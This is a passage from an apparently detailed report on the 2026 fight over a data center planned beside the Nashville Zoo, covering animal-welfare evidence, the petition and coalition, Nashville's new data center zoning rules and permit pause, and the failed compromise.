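For the zoo's gibbons, siamangs and lemurs, the groups cite research on primates. McGrath and colleagues (2024) studied how chainsaw noise affects the activity and calls of a gibbon closely related to the zoo's white-cheeked gibbons. Chainsaw noise is harsh and intermittent, so it is a poor substitute for fan noise. Duarte and colleagues (2011) found that human noise affects where urban monkeys live. Noise may be worse for the zoo's gibbons, because they can't move somewhere quieter as city monkeys can.

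To show that quiet matters to the leopards, the letter quotes a June 20, 2026, article on the Association of Zoos and Aquariums website that calls them "sensitive to auditory and visual disturbances". Heather Schwartz, the Nashville Zoo's own animal health director, wrote the article, which appeared while the zoo was campaigning against the project. She probably knows these animals as well as anyone, but she isn't an independent source.

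The research makes the zoo's fear reasonable but doesn't show that this building would stop the leopards from breeding. Much better evidence would be fairly cheap to get. Keepers could collect feces for some months to find the leopards' normal stress hormone levels, and an engineer could record the current sound at their enclosure, including low frequencies. Neither the petition nor the letter mentions such baseline measurements. Without them, it would be hard for the zoo to prove harm, or for DC BLOX to disprove it, if the data center ever opens.

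### Light at night

Good Good Good's *A 69,220-square-foot data center could be built …* quotes a June 8 statement in which the zoo says "bright security and operational lighting" can disrupt animals' "natural photo periods and rhythms". A photoperiod is the length of daylight in each 24 hours. Many species use it to tell the season and time their breeding, so bright enough light at the wrong hour could in principle interfere with both.

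The evidence offered for harm from light is thinner than for harm from noise. The Center for Biological Diversity's press release, *Letter Urges Reconsideration of Proposed Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (2026), says light from the site could alter breeding. But the letter it accompanied cites no research on artificial light, only Heather Schwartz's phrase about visual disturbances.

DC BLOX told Bragg that it would include measures to reduce light pollution, but it gave a limit only for noise, not for brightness. Light is easier to control than noise, since downward-facing hoods on lamps and a solid wall can block most of it. The company already plans concrete walls and planting along the zoo's side.

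### Diesel generators

In its statement, the zoo names both generators and cooling systems as sources of constant noise. Backup generators are idle most of the time, so this overstates their noise, but they are very loud when they run. The Indianapolis generators produce 85 dBA at 7 meters, probably with sound-reducing enclosures. By the same distance formula, one of them would produce about 69 dBA at 50 yards with no wall or building in the way, so a single generator could exceed the promised 65.

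DC BLOX says it will face the generators at its Indianapolis data center inward and test them once a month for about 30 minutes, never at night or on weekends or holidays. On its Nashville page, the company says only that the monthly tests would be brief. If it followed the Indianapolis schedule in Nashville, testing would take about six hours a year, in daytime, and the zoo could plan for it.

The data center's generators would run much longer in a long power outage than in tests. The zoo's spokesperson, Leah Trice, told the Nashville Post that the zoo lost power for nearly three days in an ice storm early in 2026. If the data center had lost power for as long, its generators would have run for about 72 hours, as much as in 12 years of tests, while the zoo itself was struggling to keep operating.

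Diesel exhaust also contains soot and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. DC BLOX promises to meet air quality limits, but regulators set those limits mainly to protect people, and the company gives no estimate of how much exhaust would drift into the zoo. A few hours of testing a year probably wouldn't do much harm, but three days of exhaust could, depending on the wind. Costa Samaras, an energy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Bragg that it was reasonable to scrutinize noise and diesel generators.

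### The Nashville crayfish

In an early post on its website, quoted by Axios, the zoo warned that data centers "threaten water quality in surrounding communities". The concern here is mostly about the Nashville crayfish, which is federally listed as endangered. According to the environmental groups' letter, it lives only in Mill Creek and its tributaries, in Davidson and Williamson counties.

One of those streams, Cathy Jo Branch, flows from the zoo's land toward Sevenmile Creek. The letter says crayfish habitat there is just over a quarter mile from the proposed campus. The press release says sensitive species, including the crayfish, are "just a few hundred feet" from the data center's footprint. That may be true of the leopards, but it contradicts the letter on the crayfish. WPLN also confused the two animals when it reported that noise and light could change the crayfish's breeding, since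 the letter's concern for the crayfish is about the water.

Silt is the main danger. Cathy Jo Branch already fails state water quality standards, partly because of sediment, and construction loosens soil that rain can wash downstream. Tennessee's environment department has granted the project a stormwater permit that covers 12.4 acres of disturbed ground, over half the lot, and lists Cathy Jo Branch as the stream receiving the runoff. The department acknowledged in the permit notice that threatened or endangered species probably live within a mile of the site and downstream of it.

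Trice adds that a retention pond filters runoff from the industrial park before it reaches the stream, and that damage to the pond would endanger the crayfish. Her concern is consistent with Metro documents on the deteriorating drainage system between the two properties.

The letter also warns that warm or contaminated water from the cooling system could harm the crayfish. This concern is weaker if DC BLOX builds the closed loop it describes, which would release no water in normal use. Trice objects that even a closed loop needs occasional flushing, but the company could send the old water to a sewer or haul it away. DC BLOX also says it will meet the state's rules on discharges.

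The Nashville crayfish is doing better than its legal status suggests. In 2019 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service proposed taking it off the endangered list because it said the threats to the species had disappeared or shrunk (*Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Removal of the Nashville Crayfish*). The Southern Environmental Law Center opposed the proposal, and the species was still listed as of the June 2026 letter. Loller and Hall reported that the population was healthy, but that some biologists wanted to keep the protection because the crayfish's range is so small (*For the endangered Nashville crayfish, its rebound is both good and bad news*).

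Loller and Hall attribute the crayfish's recovery to changes in stormwater rules. This suggests that construction near the stream can be safe for the crayfish if the builder controls runoff properly, and that careless work could reverse some of the recovery.

### What the Endangered Species Act would require

The Endangered Species Act forbids anyone to "take" an endangered animal without authorization. According to the letter, this applies to private companies and protects captive animals as well as wild ones. The word covers more than killing and capturing:

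- To harass an animal is to annoy it enough to upset its usual behavior significantly, for example its feeding or breeding, and so make injury likely. The act can be intentional or negligent.
- To harm an animal can include damaging its habitat, if the damage "actually kills or injures wildlife" by impairing essential behavior.

A case about the leopards would allege harassment, which requires only a likelihood of injury. For silt in the stream, the groups would more naturally allege harm, and they would need to show dead or injured crayfish.

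Neither would be easy to win. For captive animals, the letter relies on *Hill v. Coggins*, in which a federal appeals court applied the ban to captive grizzly bears in 2017. But the defendants were the bears' own keepers, and the court's rulings don't bind federal courts in Tennessee. For noise, the letter cites cases that discuss how the federal wildlife agency assessed off-road vehicles near wild Florida panthers and noise vibrations near wild kit foxes in California. None of these cases involved a neighbor's noise reaching a zoo animal, so a court would have to extend the law to a new situation.

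The act wouldn't necessarily stop the project either. A developer that expects to take protected animals incidentally during otherwise lawful work can apply for a permit to go ahead, but it must submit a plan that minimizes and offsets the damage "to the maximum extent practicable". The groups urged DC BLOX to study the effects and obtain any permit it needs before it prepares the site, because design changes are cheaper at that stage. The company could face civil and criminal penalties if it builds without a permit and a court later finds a violation.

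The Center for Biological Diversity says it is "prepared to take legal action", and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the zoo has consulted an environmental lawyer. DC BLOX has promised to follow local environmental requirements and ensure "no health risks to residents and animals". Its project page does not mention the crayfish or the federal act.

### The land the zoo wanted

The zoo's remaining objection is mainly about the land itself, rather than noise or light. Schwartz said the zoo had hoped to use part of the 23.5-acre lot for an education and conservation center, and had talked for years with the owner at the time, MarketStreet Enterprises, about buying it. Ferreira adds that MarketStreet's website listed the zoo as one of its tenants.

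This is a loss for the zoo, but it isn't evidence that the data center would hurt any animal. The zoo never owned the land, and the owner was free to sell to someone else. The same objection would apply to a quiet office building. It is also the easiest objection for DC BLOX to meet, and Praino reported that in July the company offered to give the zoo part of the property as part of a compromise. The zoo rejected the whole compromise, which would still have put a 10 MW data center next door.

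## How the zoo's petition became a broad coalition

When the zoo's board turned down that compromise in July, the zoo's chief executive, Rick Schwartz, cited the petition, then about seven weeks old, as one reason. Praino quotes him as saying the zoo would not abandon "the 563,000 members of this community and beyond" who had supported it.

In February 2026, the mayor's economic development office advised DC BLOX to discuss the data center's location with the zoo and the district's Council member, according to the Nashville Scene. The company announced the project on May 20 without having met with zoo officials. Two weeks later, the zoo started a petition on Change.org.

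### How fast the petition grew

Reports differ on when the petition launched. NewsChannel 5 gives Wednesday, June 3, West Kentucky Star's *Nashville zoo collects 248,000 names on petition* gives June 2, and *Nashville rises in opposition to proposed data center next to city zoo* (Bender, 2026) gives June 5. June 5 can't be right, because the petition already had 19,852 signatures on the afternoon of June 4.

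| Date in 2026 | Signatures | Average per day since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | 19,852 | – | NewsChannel 5 |
| June 6 (night) | about 248,000 | about 100,000 | West Kentucky Star |
| June 10 | 375,000 | about 32,000 | TechRadar |
| June 17 | 460,000 | about 12,000 | Bender |
| June 29 | 533,700 | about 6,000 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| July 24 | 563,000 | about 1,200 | Praino |

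The petition had collected about 44 percent of its July signature total by the first Saturday night. NewsChannel 5 reported 180,000 signatures early on, and other outlets were still repeating that figure on June 8, when the true number was closer to 300,000.

The country singer Brad Paisley helped the petition grow, but he probably didn't start the rush of signatures, though he often gets credit for it. He posted his first video on Saturday, June 6, and the petition had more than 227,000 signatures that same day, according to ABC News' *More than 227,000 sign petition opposing data center next to zoo* (2026). Unless nearly all those people signed within hours of his post, most of them found the petition some other way. His video may well explain why it gained another 127,000 signatures over the next four days.

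### How many signers live in Nashville

Nobody has published a breakdown of where the signers live, but the petition's 563,000 signatures nearly equal the number of adults in Davidson County. The 2020 census counted 715,884 residents, about a fifth of them children, which leaves roughly 570,000 adults. Even if half of those adults had signed, which would be extraordinary, about half of the signatures would have come from outside the county.

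The comments on the petition confirm that some did. NewsChannel 5 quotes one from a woman listed under Murfreesboro, a city in the next county. She also writes that she lives behind the zoo and loves hearing the gibbons hoot, so either she has moved or the listed towns aren't very reliable. Still, Change.org evidently records some kind of location, so the zoo could probably answer most of the question by publishing totals by county.

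The petition can't show that most Nashvillians oppose the data center, because it counts only opponents and takes less than a minute to sign. It does show that the zoo could quickly reach a very large number of people who cared enough to sign, and Metro's politicians could reasonably expect many thousands of them to be voters. The crowds at the June and July public hearings are better evidence of local feeling, because people waited hours to speak. But people who wait that long are also the ones who care most, so a random survey of county residents would be more informative than either the petition or the hearings.

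### Who joined, and why

Neighbors had reasons to object apart from the animals. The area already has frequent power outages, according to the zoo's spokesperson, Leah Trice, and residents feared that a large new user of electricity would make them worse. Others objected because they like living near a zoo. In an early post quoted by Axios, the zoo described the neighborhood as "already facing economic challenges".

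The schools' role is less clear. Schwartz and the zoo's board chairman, Butch Spyridon, both named schools among the places that need protection. The Nashville Zoo petition lists the city's school board, the Metro Council, the mayor and the vice mayor as "decision makers", meaning the officials the zoo hoped to persuade. Bender reports that they all support the petition, which seems to be a misreading.

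One of those officials, the zoo's Republican Council member Courtney Johnston, replied to the signers within days, on June 9. In *Courtney Johnston's response* (Johnston, 2026), she lists a proposed moratorium, amendments to the data center bill and her appeal against the zoning classification, and says she and zoo officials are consulting lawyers together. She had the clearest motive of any politician involved because the zoo and its neighbors are her constituents.

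Mayor Freddie O'Connell took a public position in mid-June, when the petition had passed 400,000 signatures. WPLN reported that he signed an executive order giving Metro departments two months to study the effects of large data centers and recommend policies, and that he backed the Council's proposed pause on permits. His office had known about the project since February. It is unclear how much the public reaction changed his mind and how much it made him act sooner on doubts he already had. The February advice to talk to the zoo suggests that his staff, at least, expected trouble.

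U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican ally of President Trump, joined the same week. She was then the leading candidate for governor, and the next governor would shape Tennessee's data center policy, according to Axios' *Sen. Blackburn takes issue with data center planned near Nashville Zoo* (2026). Blackburn, who had served on the zoo's board when it was getting started, called the zoo an educational resource for children and "an important economic engine". She said the company should reconsider the location because many other Tennessee communities wanted data centers. Her support made it hard to dismiss the campaign as a Democratic cause, though many of its Council allies were Democrats.

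Paisley also had a connection to the zoo through his wife, the actress Kimberly Williams-Paisley, a former member of its board. His first video was about the zoo and the look of the building, which he called a "monstrosity". In a second video later in June, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, he argued that AI companies take musicians' work without permission and put them out of jobs, and that DC BLOX was treating Nashville in much the same way. Sheryl Crow and the Christian singer Brandon Lake commented that they would sign the petition, and Jack White of the White Stripes and the country singer Morgane Stapleton left supportive comments.

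Nashville's economy depends partly on music, so the comparison was likely to resonate there. It applies less well to a connectivity hub, but musicians could not know whether the tenants would run AI systems.

The Center for Biological Diversity and the Southern Environmental Law Center joined the coalition on June 25 with their letter about endangered species. They brought legal expertise and some local ties. Laurel Jobe, the attorney who spoke for the Center for Biological Diversity, is from Nashville.

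### Against this site, or against data centers

These allies agreed that DC BLOX should not build beside the zoo, but they disagreed about almost everything beyond that.

The zoo's leaders objected only to the location. In CoStar News' *Nashville Zoo opposes building a data center next door to animals* (2026), Spyridon says the board is "not necessarily opposed to data centers in general", but he would keep them away from neighborhoods, schools and zoos. Blackburn took a similar view but was friendlier to the industry, because she expected data centers to contribute a good deal to the state's growth.

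Johnston wanted rules on where data centers could go and how large they could be. She told Axios that some people wanted to ban them from the whole county, but said, "That's not reality." Rollin Horton, who sponsored the new zoning rules, had started working on them after seeing the effects of data centers in Memphis and elsewhere, before the public knew about the zoo site. He told Axios that his proposal was "not an anti-AI bill" (*What to know about Nashville's data center debate*, 2026).

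Many of the people they represented did want a ban. McCarthy reported that one speaker at the June 11 hearing said, "We do not want data centers in our city." A petition signer from Antioch, in southeast Nashville, wrote that it was "disgusting" to put a data center anywhere and "inhumane" to put one next to a zoo. According to Bender, who writes for the left-wing site People's World, many in Nashville also worried that data centers could support surveillance and war planning.

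The petition's wording suited both groups. It opens with a warning that "AI Data Centers are being built at an alarming pace" and mentions strained power grids and depleted resources nationwide, but it opposes only one building. Someone who wanted a national ban could sign it, and so could someone who cared only about the zoo's leopards. This helps explain why the petition drew 563,000 signatures, but it also means that the total doesn't measure support for any particular data center policy.

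A second Nashville project shows where the coalition might have split. Fisk University, a historically Black institution with 1,055 students, wants to put a 100,000-square-foot data center on its campus in north Nashville. The building would be almost 50 percent larger than DC BLOX's first. Some residents and alumni oppose it, while others support it because the university is short of money and could earn rent from tenants. Taken literally, Spyridon's rule would seem to exclude the Fisk project too, since the campus is in a residential part of the city, but a coalition member who cared only about the zoo's animals would have no reason to object to it.

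### The project's defenders

Within Nashville, most of the public defense of the building came from DC BLOX. Its attorney, Doug Sloan, told Axios that critics were acting on fear instead of facts, and that the project would meet the city's rules on sound, light, stormwater and power. His criticism is fair when applied to the claims of a giant AI campus, but the company had given the public few facts about noise, the zoo's main concern.

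Supporters also make a broader economic case for data centers, saying they create construction work, help nearby technology businesses and supply the computing that a growing AI industry needs. Building unions have made the jobs argument most forcefully. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, told Fortune (2026) that data centers "create a hell of a lot of construction jobs" for local people. He advises communities to bargain for better plans or money for schools instead of just refusing. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* reports that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against bans on data center construction.

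Neither union statement was about Nashville, and other unions disagree. Jamie Brown, co-president of National Nurses United, called the rapid spread of AI data centers a public health and environmental crisis. Bair's advice still applies to the zoo, because DC BLOX offered it a smaller project and some land, and the board voted unanimously to refuse both. A building trades leader might reasonably see that refusal as a wasted opportunity, but the zoo thought no offer was worth accepting if it left a data center next door.

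Another group defended the owner's rights without necessarily supporting the data center. Five Council members voted in August against letting the city take the land. One of them, Ginny Welsch, told the Council that governments should condemn property only when they need that particular land for a specific purpose. She called this use of the power "a gross misuse" driven by emotion, the Nashville Scene reported, and feared that the city would use other emotional issues to justify taking people's property. Joy Styles, a Council member who was running for mayor, had already called O'Connell's plan a "knee-jerk reaction" that would bring "guaranteed lawsuits", according to the Nashville Scene. Styles had an obvious interest in criticizing the incumbent, but her warning about lawsuits was sensible.

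The fullest version of the property-rights argument came from outside Tennessee. In *Stealing land in data center fight*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, Dew (2026) argues that a farmer who refuses to sell to a data center and a company that lawfully buys land for one have the same right, so courts should protect both. He also argues that Congress should not give data center developers the power to take land, as it did for gas pipeline companies in 1947. Walayat (2026) reports that power companies are already using eminent domain to seize land for data centers.

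Dew is consistent, which makes his argument harder to dismiss as a favor to the industry. He overstates when he writes that Nashville wants the land "so nobody can use it", since the city says it needs office space. He also argues that developers don't need special powers, because a data center, unlike a pipeline, can go in another county or state. The zoo could use the same reasoning to argue that DC BLOX should build elsewhere.

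### Threats against the seller

In early summer, before the sale closed, Trice told the Nashville Post that MarketStreet Enterprises, the local firm selling the land to DC BLOX, had received threats tied to the dispute. The story, which the Nashville Scene republished, does not describe the threats or identify who made them. Trice had little reason to invent the threats, because they reflected badly on her own side.

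The zoo condemned the threats. Trice wrote that threatening anyone on either side of the dispute, or their relatives, was unacceptable and distracted from the zoo's goal. The zoo couldn't control what each of its hundreds of thousands of supporters did, and most of them were strangers to it. The company being threatened had already agreed to sell by then, so it had little left to decide.

### What a zoo added

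Opposition to data centers was common in 2026, even where no zoo was involved. Walayat reports that about 70 percent of Americans say "not in my backyard" to data centers. Bender cites Gallup for the same share but describes it as opposition to data center construction, which is a stronger claim. A person can refuse to live beside a data center and still want the country to build them, much as Blackburn does.

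By August, more than 200 communities and at least 14 states were considering moratoriums or other restrictions, according to CoStar News. Some places had already acted. New York State paused development permits for a year, and Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* describes a unanimous vote after "immense public outcry". At least nine rural cities and counties in Tennessee had moratoriums by mid-June. These places acted without a zoo's campaign, and Nashville would probably have adopted some restrictions without one too, since Horton was already drafting his bill.

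The zoo focused this general unease on one piece of land. Nashville already had nine data centers running and a tenth under construction before the subject became a big local controversy. Schwartz told Bragg that he knew of no other accredited zoo in the country that had publicly fought a data center next door. Most developers face groups of homeowners, who have to find each other, raise money and persuade reporters to come. The zoo already had 1.4 million visitors a year, a spokesperson, a land use attorney and former board members with famous names.

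Other petitions on Change.org give a rough idea of how much the zoo's name helped. *Shut down the data system next to Nashville Zoo*, which an individual started over the same leopards, had 445 signatures at one point, and *Stop data center construction in Nashville* had 252. The zoo's petition had more than a thousand times as many for nearly the same cause, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who had signed it had little reason to sign another.

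Animals also made the campaign unusually easy to support. Klawans writes that the dispute brought animal rights into the national argument over data centers, which had mostly been about electricity, water and how noise affects people. Politicians may look less hostile to business when they side with a zoo against a data center than when they side with homeowners. Blackburn, for example, supported the zoo and praised the industry in the same speech. Paisley told his followers that a win in Nashville would set a precedent for other communities, but most of those communities won't have endangered animals to help them win support.

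## The Metro Council's new data center rules and permit pause

Councilmember Rollin Horton filed his bill to regulate data centers on May 26, 2026, about a week before the zoo started its petition. He represents part of West Nashville, not the zoo's district. By mid-June, 26 of the Council's 40 members had signed on as sponsors, so some version of the bill was almost certain to pass. The debate that summer was mostly about how strict the bill should be and whether Metro should stop issuing permits in the meantime.

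### What the rules require

The bill, BL2026-1391, makes data centers a separate use in the zoning code. It defines a data center as a room, building or facility used primarily to house and run computer systems, along with supporting equipment such as cooling systems, generators and substations. It sorts them into five classes by size and power.

The table follows the version of the bill in the Metropolitan Planning Commission's *Staff Reports* (2026), which city planners had revised by June 25. The Council amended the bill again in July, but news accounts of the final rules match this version on most of the main points.

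| Class | Size (square feet) | Power | Where allowed | Distance from zoos, homes, schools, daycares and parks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory | up to 5,000 | up to 1 MW | Inside a building with another main use | None |
| Small | up to 20,000 | up to 5 MW | Industrial and some commercial and downtown zones | 100 feet |
| Medium | 20,000 to 100,000 | 5 to 20 MW | Three industrial zones | 500 feet |
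| Large | 100,000 to 500,000 | 20 to 100 MW | Two of those three zones | Half a mile |
| Campus | over 500,000 | over 100 MW | Nowhere in the county | – |

A medium data center that meets the conditions can get an ordinary permit. A large one needs a special exception from the Board of Zoning Appeals, which holds a public hearing first.

The draft makes it hard for a developer to understate a project's scale. A project's size includes outdoor equipment, such as substations and electrical yards, and its power capacity is the highest figure in any plan, utility request, financing document or marketing material. The first permit application must cover all later phases, and a developer may not split a project into separate buildings or lots to qualify for a lower class.

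Data centers of every permitted class must also follow these operating rules:

- Noise may not exceed 65 decibels by day, or 55 from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., at any property line.
- Cooling must use a closed loop, without evaporation.
- Generators must meet a federal emission standard called Tier 4 and stand behind a sound-reducing wall. Operators may test them for up to 10 hours a month, between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m.

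Applicants must show that Nashville Electric Service has agreed to supply the power and that the water utility has enough capacity. They must also measure the existing background noise before they build, a measurement that has been missing from the Grassmere Park dispute.

### How the DC BLOX project would fare

DC BLOX and the city disagree about whether these rules apply to the company's project. If they do, the project fails, mainly because of the distance rule.

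The June draft measures the distance between the nearest points of the two lots, not between the buildings. DC BLOX's lot borders the zoo's, so the distance is zero wherever the building stands on the lot. Even a small data center would be too close. The company could put only an accessory data center there, such as a 5,000-square-foot server room in an office building.

| Rule in the June draft | First building alone (10 MW) | Both buildings (50 MW) |
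|---|---|---|
| Class | Medium, if outdoor equipment doesn't take it past 100,000 square feet | Large |
| Zone | Passes | Fails |
| Distance from the zoo | Fails (500 feet) | Fails (half a mile) |
| Daytime noise | Passes if the company keeps its promise | Same |
| Nighttime noise | Fails unless quieter than promised | Same |
| Closed-loop cooling | Passes | Probably passes |
| Height limit of 75 feet | Passes | Probably passes |
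| Generator testing | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Generator emissions | Unknown | Unknown |
| 15 percent renewable power | Unknown | Unknown |

Horton's statement that this type of data center must be half a mile from the zoo fits the rule for the large class. Even without the second building, the first could fall into that class if DC BLOX built the planned 72,000-square-foot substation with it. Otherwise it would need to be only 500 feet away, unless the Council raised that distance in July. The ban on campuses would not affect the project because the two buildings and the substation total about 340,000 or 400,000 square feet, below the limit of 500,000. The total depends on the size of the second building, which reports put at either 202,000 or 261,000 square feet.

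The noise limit is the rule most relevant to the animals. The new nighttime limit is 55 dB(A), which is 10 decibels below the level DC BLOX has offered at the property line. It is also 30 decibels below what the company gives as the old zoning limit, so it allows a thousandth of the sound power.

The noise limit may be even stricter, because the June draft states it in plain decibels rather than dB(A), which gives less weight to low frequencies. If Metro enforces the text literally, the limit would cover the low-frequency sound that worries the zoo.

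The planners expected these limits to prevent harmful effects on residents and wildlife. Edward Henley, a Planning Commission member, was less sure. He said several studies had found meaningful effects on wildlife at about 40 decibels. By the same rough distance calculation as before, 55 decibels at the property line would fade to about 40 at the leopards' breeding enclosure.

### The June 11 hearing

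Henley was speaking at the Planning Commission's June 11 hearing, after many residents had waited outside in 93-degree heat. In NewsChannel 5's *We do not want them anywhere*, Horton calls the turnout the largest in the commission's history. One speaker adapted Dr. Seuss: "We do not want them near a fox."

The Metropolitan Planning Commission's *Draft Minutes* (2026) list 148 speakers. Of these, 123 supported the proposal, 23 opposed data centers in general, one opposed the proposal, and one, DC BLOX's attorney Doug Sloan, spoke in favor of data centers. In *Data Centers & Planning Commission*, Flynn (2026), a resident who supported the bill, counts 148 people for it and one against. Her total must include people who would have preferred a ban. She writes that the lone opponent was DC BLOX's chief revenue officer and that the crowd booed him when he ran past his two minutes. She may have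 confused him with Sloan.

The commissioners had more doubts than the crowd. Kathy Leslie thought 100 feet was too short a distance for small data centers. Matt Smith wondered whether clustering data centers, for example at the airport, would be better than keeping them half a mile apart. Planners later replied that clusters might save on infrastructure but could make it harder for utilities to spread the load.

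Commissioner Dundon, who represents the mayor, asked who would check all the annual compliance reports and how many lots would remain available for data centers. She also objected to limiting generators to 72 consecutive hours of use, because outages can last longer, as they did after the previous winter's storm.

When Dundon asked how the bill applied to the site near the zoo, the commission's lawyer, Hannah Zeitlin, told members to consider the county as a whole rather than any pending project. The commission voted 8–0 to return to the bill on June 25, suspending its usual four-week wait so the Council could have a recommendation before its own hearing.

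### Amendments and the final vote

The planners' June 25 draft addressed some of these concerns. It let generators run longer in emergencies, added prisons to the list of protected places, and barred medium and large data centers within half a mile of the main corridors of the city's transit program. It also raised the required share of renewable power from 10 to 15 percent.

The ban on data centers above 500,000 square feet remained. On June 11 the planners were still unsure whether a ban was wise, but two weeks later they recommended keeping it, partly because other cities were adopting similar bans. They also closed a gap in the original text, where the large class ended at 499,000 square feet and the ban began at 500,000.

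On July 7, nearly 200 people spoke to the Council in favor of restrictions at a meeting that ran well past midnight. Many spoke about the zoo, while others were more concerned about the power grid and water supply. Rita Pfeiffer told WPLN that the proposed rules would not be enough, and asked why the city was "reactively drafting rushed policy because of public outrage". The permit pause had a separate hearing that took only nine minutes, according to Metro Council Watch's *Metropolitan Council*.

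The Council passed both measures on July 21. The Nashville Scene reported that the votes were unanimous. Members debated the rules for about 20 minutes and the pause for five. A companion bill on building materials, BL2026-1392, passed the same night.

The Council added several amendments before the vote. Developers must prepare emergency response plans, notify nearby owners and renters, and report their water and power use. Another amendment allows fossil fuel generators only during a defined emergency. Councilmember Clay Capp added incentives for developers who get at least half their power from renewable sources, and a local definition of "renewable". In WPLN's *Nashville passes first regulations on data centers as city officials promise*, Capp explains that the city needed its own definition because Tennessee law counts one fossil fuel as renewable.

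### The permit pause

Courtney Johnston, the Council member whose district includes the zoo, sponsored the pause. State law allows a moratorium only through an ordinance that the planning commission has reviewed, according to Nashville's *Executive Order 59*, so the mayor could not impose one by executive order.

Johnston first tried to introduce the bill on June 2, but it was late, and under the Council's rules two members' objections were enough to block it. A week later it passed its first vote 26 to 1, with 13 members absent, according to Metro Council Watch's *BL2026-1448* (2026).

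Delishia Porterfield, a sponsor of Horton's bill, cast the only vote against the pause. According to Flynn, she feared lawsuits and thought the pause was unnecessary because the permanent rules were moving quickly. Horton also argued that it was unnecessary, but he voted for it. In an email, Councilmember Cortese (2026) defended the pause as a way to keep Metro from approving data centers under outdated categories before the new rules were finished.

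The pause applied countywide and barred the codes and water departments from accepting, processing, approving or issuing zoning, building or grading permits for data centers of any size. The June 25 draft exempted only server rooms under 500 square feet and ordinary workstations.

Metro's lawyers said the pause would also cover projects with vested rights. Such a project would get no permits during the pause, but could afterward build under the rules in force when its rights vested. The pause could therefore delay DC BLOX but not, by itself, make the company follow the new rules. DC BLOX sued over the pause in August.

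The zoo wanted the pause. In a statement quoted in Montesinos's *Metro Council passes data center restrictions, moratorium amid Nashville Zoo concerns*, it said the pause gave "the Zoo, our attorney, and lobbyists time" to find a permanent way to stop the project.

As drafted, the pause would have lasted until November 1 or until the new rules took effect, whichever came first. Because the Council passed the rules the same night as the pause, it would have ended almost as soon as it began. Before passing the bill, the Council moved the end date to December 1 and evidently dropped the provision for an earlier end. Johnston said the extra time would let members refine the policy, especially on the environment.

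Some news reports call this a six-month pause, but the time from the final vote on July 21 to December 1 is 133 days, a little over four months. The six-month figure probably starts from June 2, when Johnston first tried to introduce the bill, since that is almost exactly six months before December 1. But the pause took legal effect only when the city published notice of it, which the clerk had to do within five days of the final vote.

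### Fisk University's data center

The rules also affect Fisk University's plan. Its data center would occupy 70,000 of the proposed building's 100,000 square feet, almost the same floor area as DC BLOX's first building, but with a capacity of 30 MW. That is about 430 watts per square foot, roughly three times the figure for Grassmere Park. Flynn puts the cost at $400 million, part of a $1 billion campus plan.

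Fisk's project would use enough power to count as a large data center, so it would need an industrial zone, a special exception and half a mile between it and the nearest home. Flynn describes the site as beside a dormitory and across a field from what looks like public housing, so it would almost certainly fail the distance requirement. It would also be far too big to count as an accessory to the university.

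Fisk's president, Agenia Clark, said she expected the center to be nonintrusive, and the university promised to limit its energy and water use. A petition against the center had 12,405 signatures by mid-June, and State Representative Justin Jones led a protest on campus. Horton told the Nashville Scene that his bill was not a direct response to Fisk's plan.

Flynn opposes the site but thinks critics should be fair to Fisk. Vanderbilt University and Meharry Medical College opened data centers, and she found little or no public consultation beforehand. Fisk also has far less money than Vanderbilt. The new rules would add to Fisk's disadvantage, because existing data centers can keep operating and expand under the standards in force when they opened. The planners warned that the rules might be too restrictive for data centers that serve a single institution, and promised more research.

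Fisk has said it is willing to follow the new rules. Whether it has to may depend on when it applies for permits. Zeitlin told the commission that the rules could cover Fisk, but WPLN reported in July that they might not apply to either disputed project.

### Too weak, too strict or too fast

Several speakers on June 11 said even half a mile was too close. Richard Massey, an activist from Memphis, urged Nashville to require environmental impact studies and quarterly reports on power demand. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy wanted a cap of 25 MW on backup fossil fuel generation to keep developers from using emergency generators as private power plants. That cap probably wouldn't have constrained DC BLOX's first building, but it might have affected the full campus.

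Horton seemed to share some of these worries. He said the bill should be "as strong as it possibly can be" and asked the planners whether its distances were long enough. He defended the sliding scale, arguing that small data centers need less separation than large ones.

The case that the rules are too strict is strongest for large data centers. The planners found that cities in the Southeast and Southwest typically require 100 to 600 feet between a data center and homes, schools or parks. The longest distance they found in Tennessee was 1,500 feet, in Jonesborough. Nashville requires half a mile, or 2,640 feet, and a circle of that radius around a single house covers about 500 acres. The 500 feet it requires for medium data centers is within the usual range.

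Flynn writes that Dundon asked whether the bill was a de facto ban. The planners said on June 11 that the largest permitted data centers could go only in Cockrill Bend in west Nashville and at the edge of the county. Cockrill Bend has a large prison complex, so adding prisons to the list may have ruled out much of the remaining land. Horton generally answered such complaints by saying that the bill regulates the harms data centers have caused elsewhere.

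The complaint about haste is also fair. The rules went from filing to final passage in eight weeks, and the planners recommended them while still studying some of the standards. Flynn reported that Jessica Farr, who chaired the June 11 hearing, said she had never seen the commission handle anything so significant so quickly. But a slower process would have left the city without rules for longer, while developers could still apply for permits. Mayor O'Connell treated the July rules as a first version and said the city had until December to decide on any adjustments.

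## The failed compromise and the city's move to take the land

While the Council worked on its rules, the mayor's office arranged talks between DC BLOX and the zoo. On June 29, 2026, the office also filed a bill to take the land by eminent domain. The company negotiated through July knowing that the city might take the property regardless of how the talks ended.

### The talks

DC BLOX was hopeful at first. Shortly before the Council's July 7 meeting, it said in a statement reported by the Nashville Scene that it could change its designs to address specific concerns and that a dialogue had finally begun. A few hours before the meeting, it sent reporters a press release about "productive discussions" with the zoo's chief executive, Rick Schwartz, and its board chairman, Butch Spyridon. According to the company's project page, the talks covered environmental and animal care concerns and "potential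 reductions in scale".

Mayor Freddie O'Connell replied the same day. According to WPLN, he called the company's account "wishful thinking" and "divorced from reality" and said the timing suggested an attempt to disrupt that night's votes. His office said it still intended to pursue eminent domain.

It is less clear what he thought was false. In his quoted remarks, he never denies that the parties met. The company probably didn't invent the part about scale, since it offered a smaller project about two weeks later. The release also used the word "collaborative", which was harder to justify because the mayor was trying to take the land and the zoo was collecting signatures against the building.

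### The rejected memorandum

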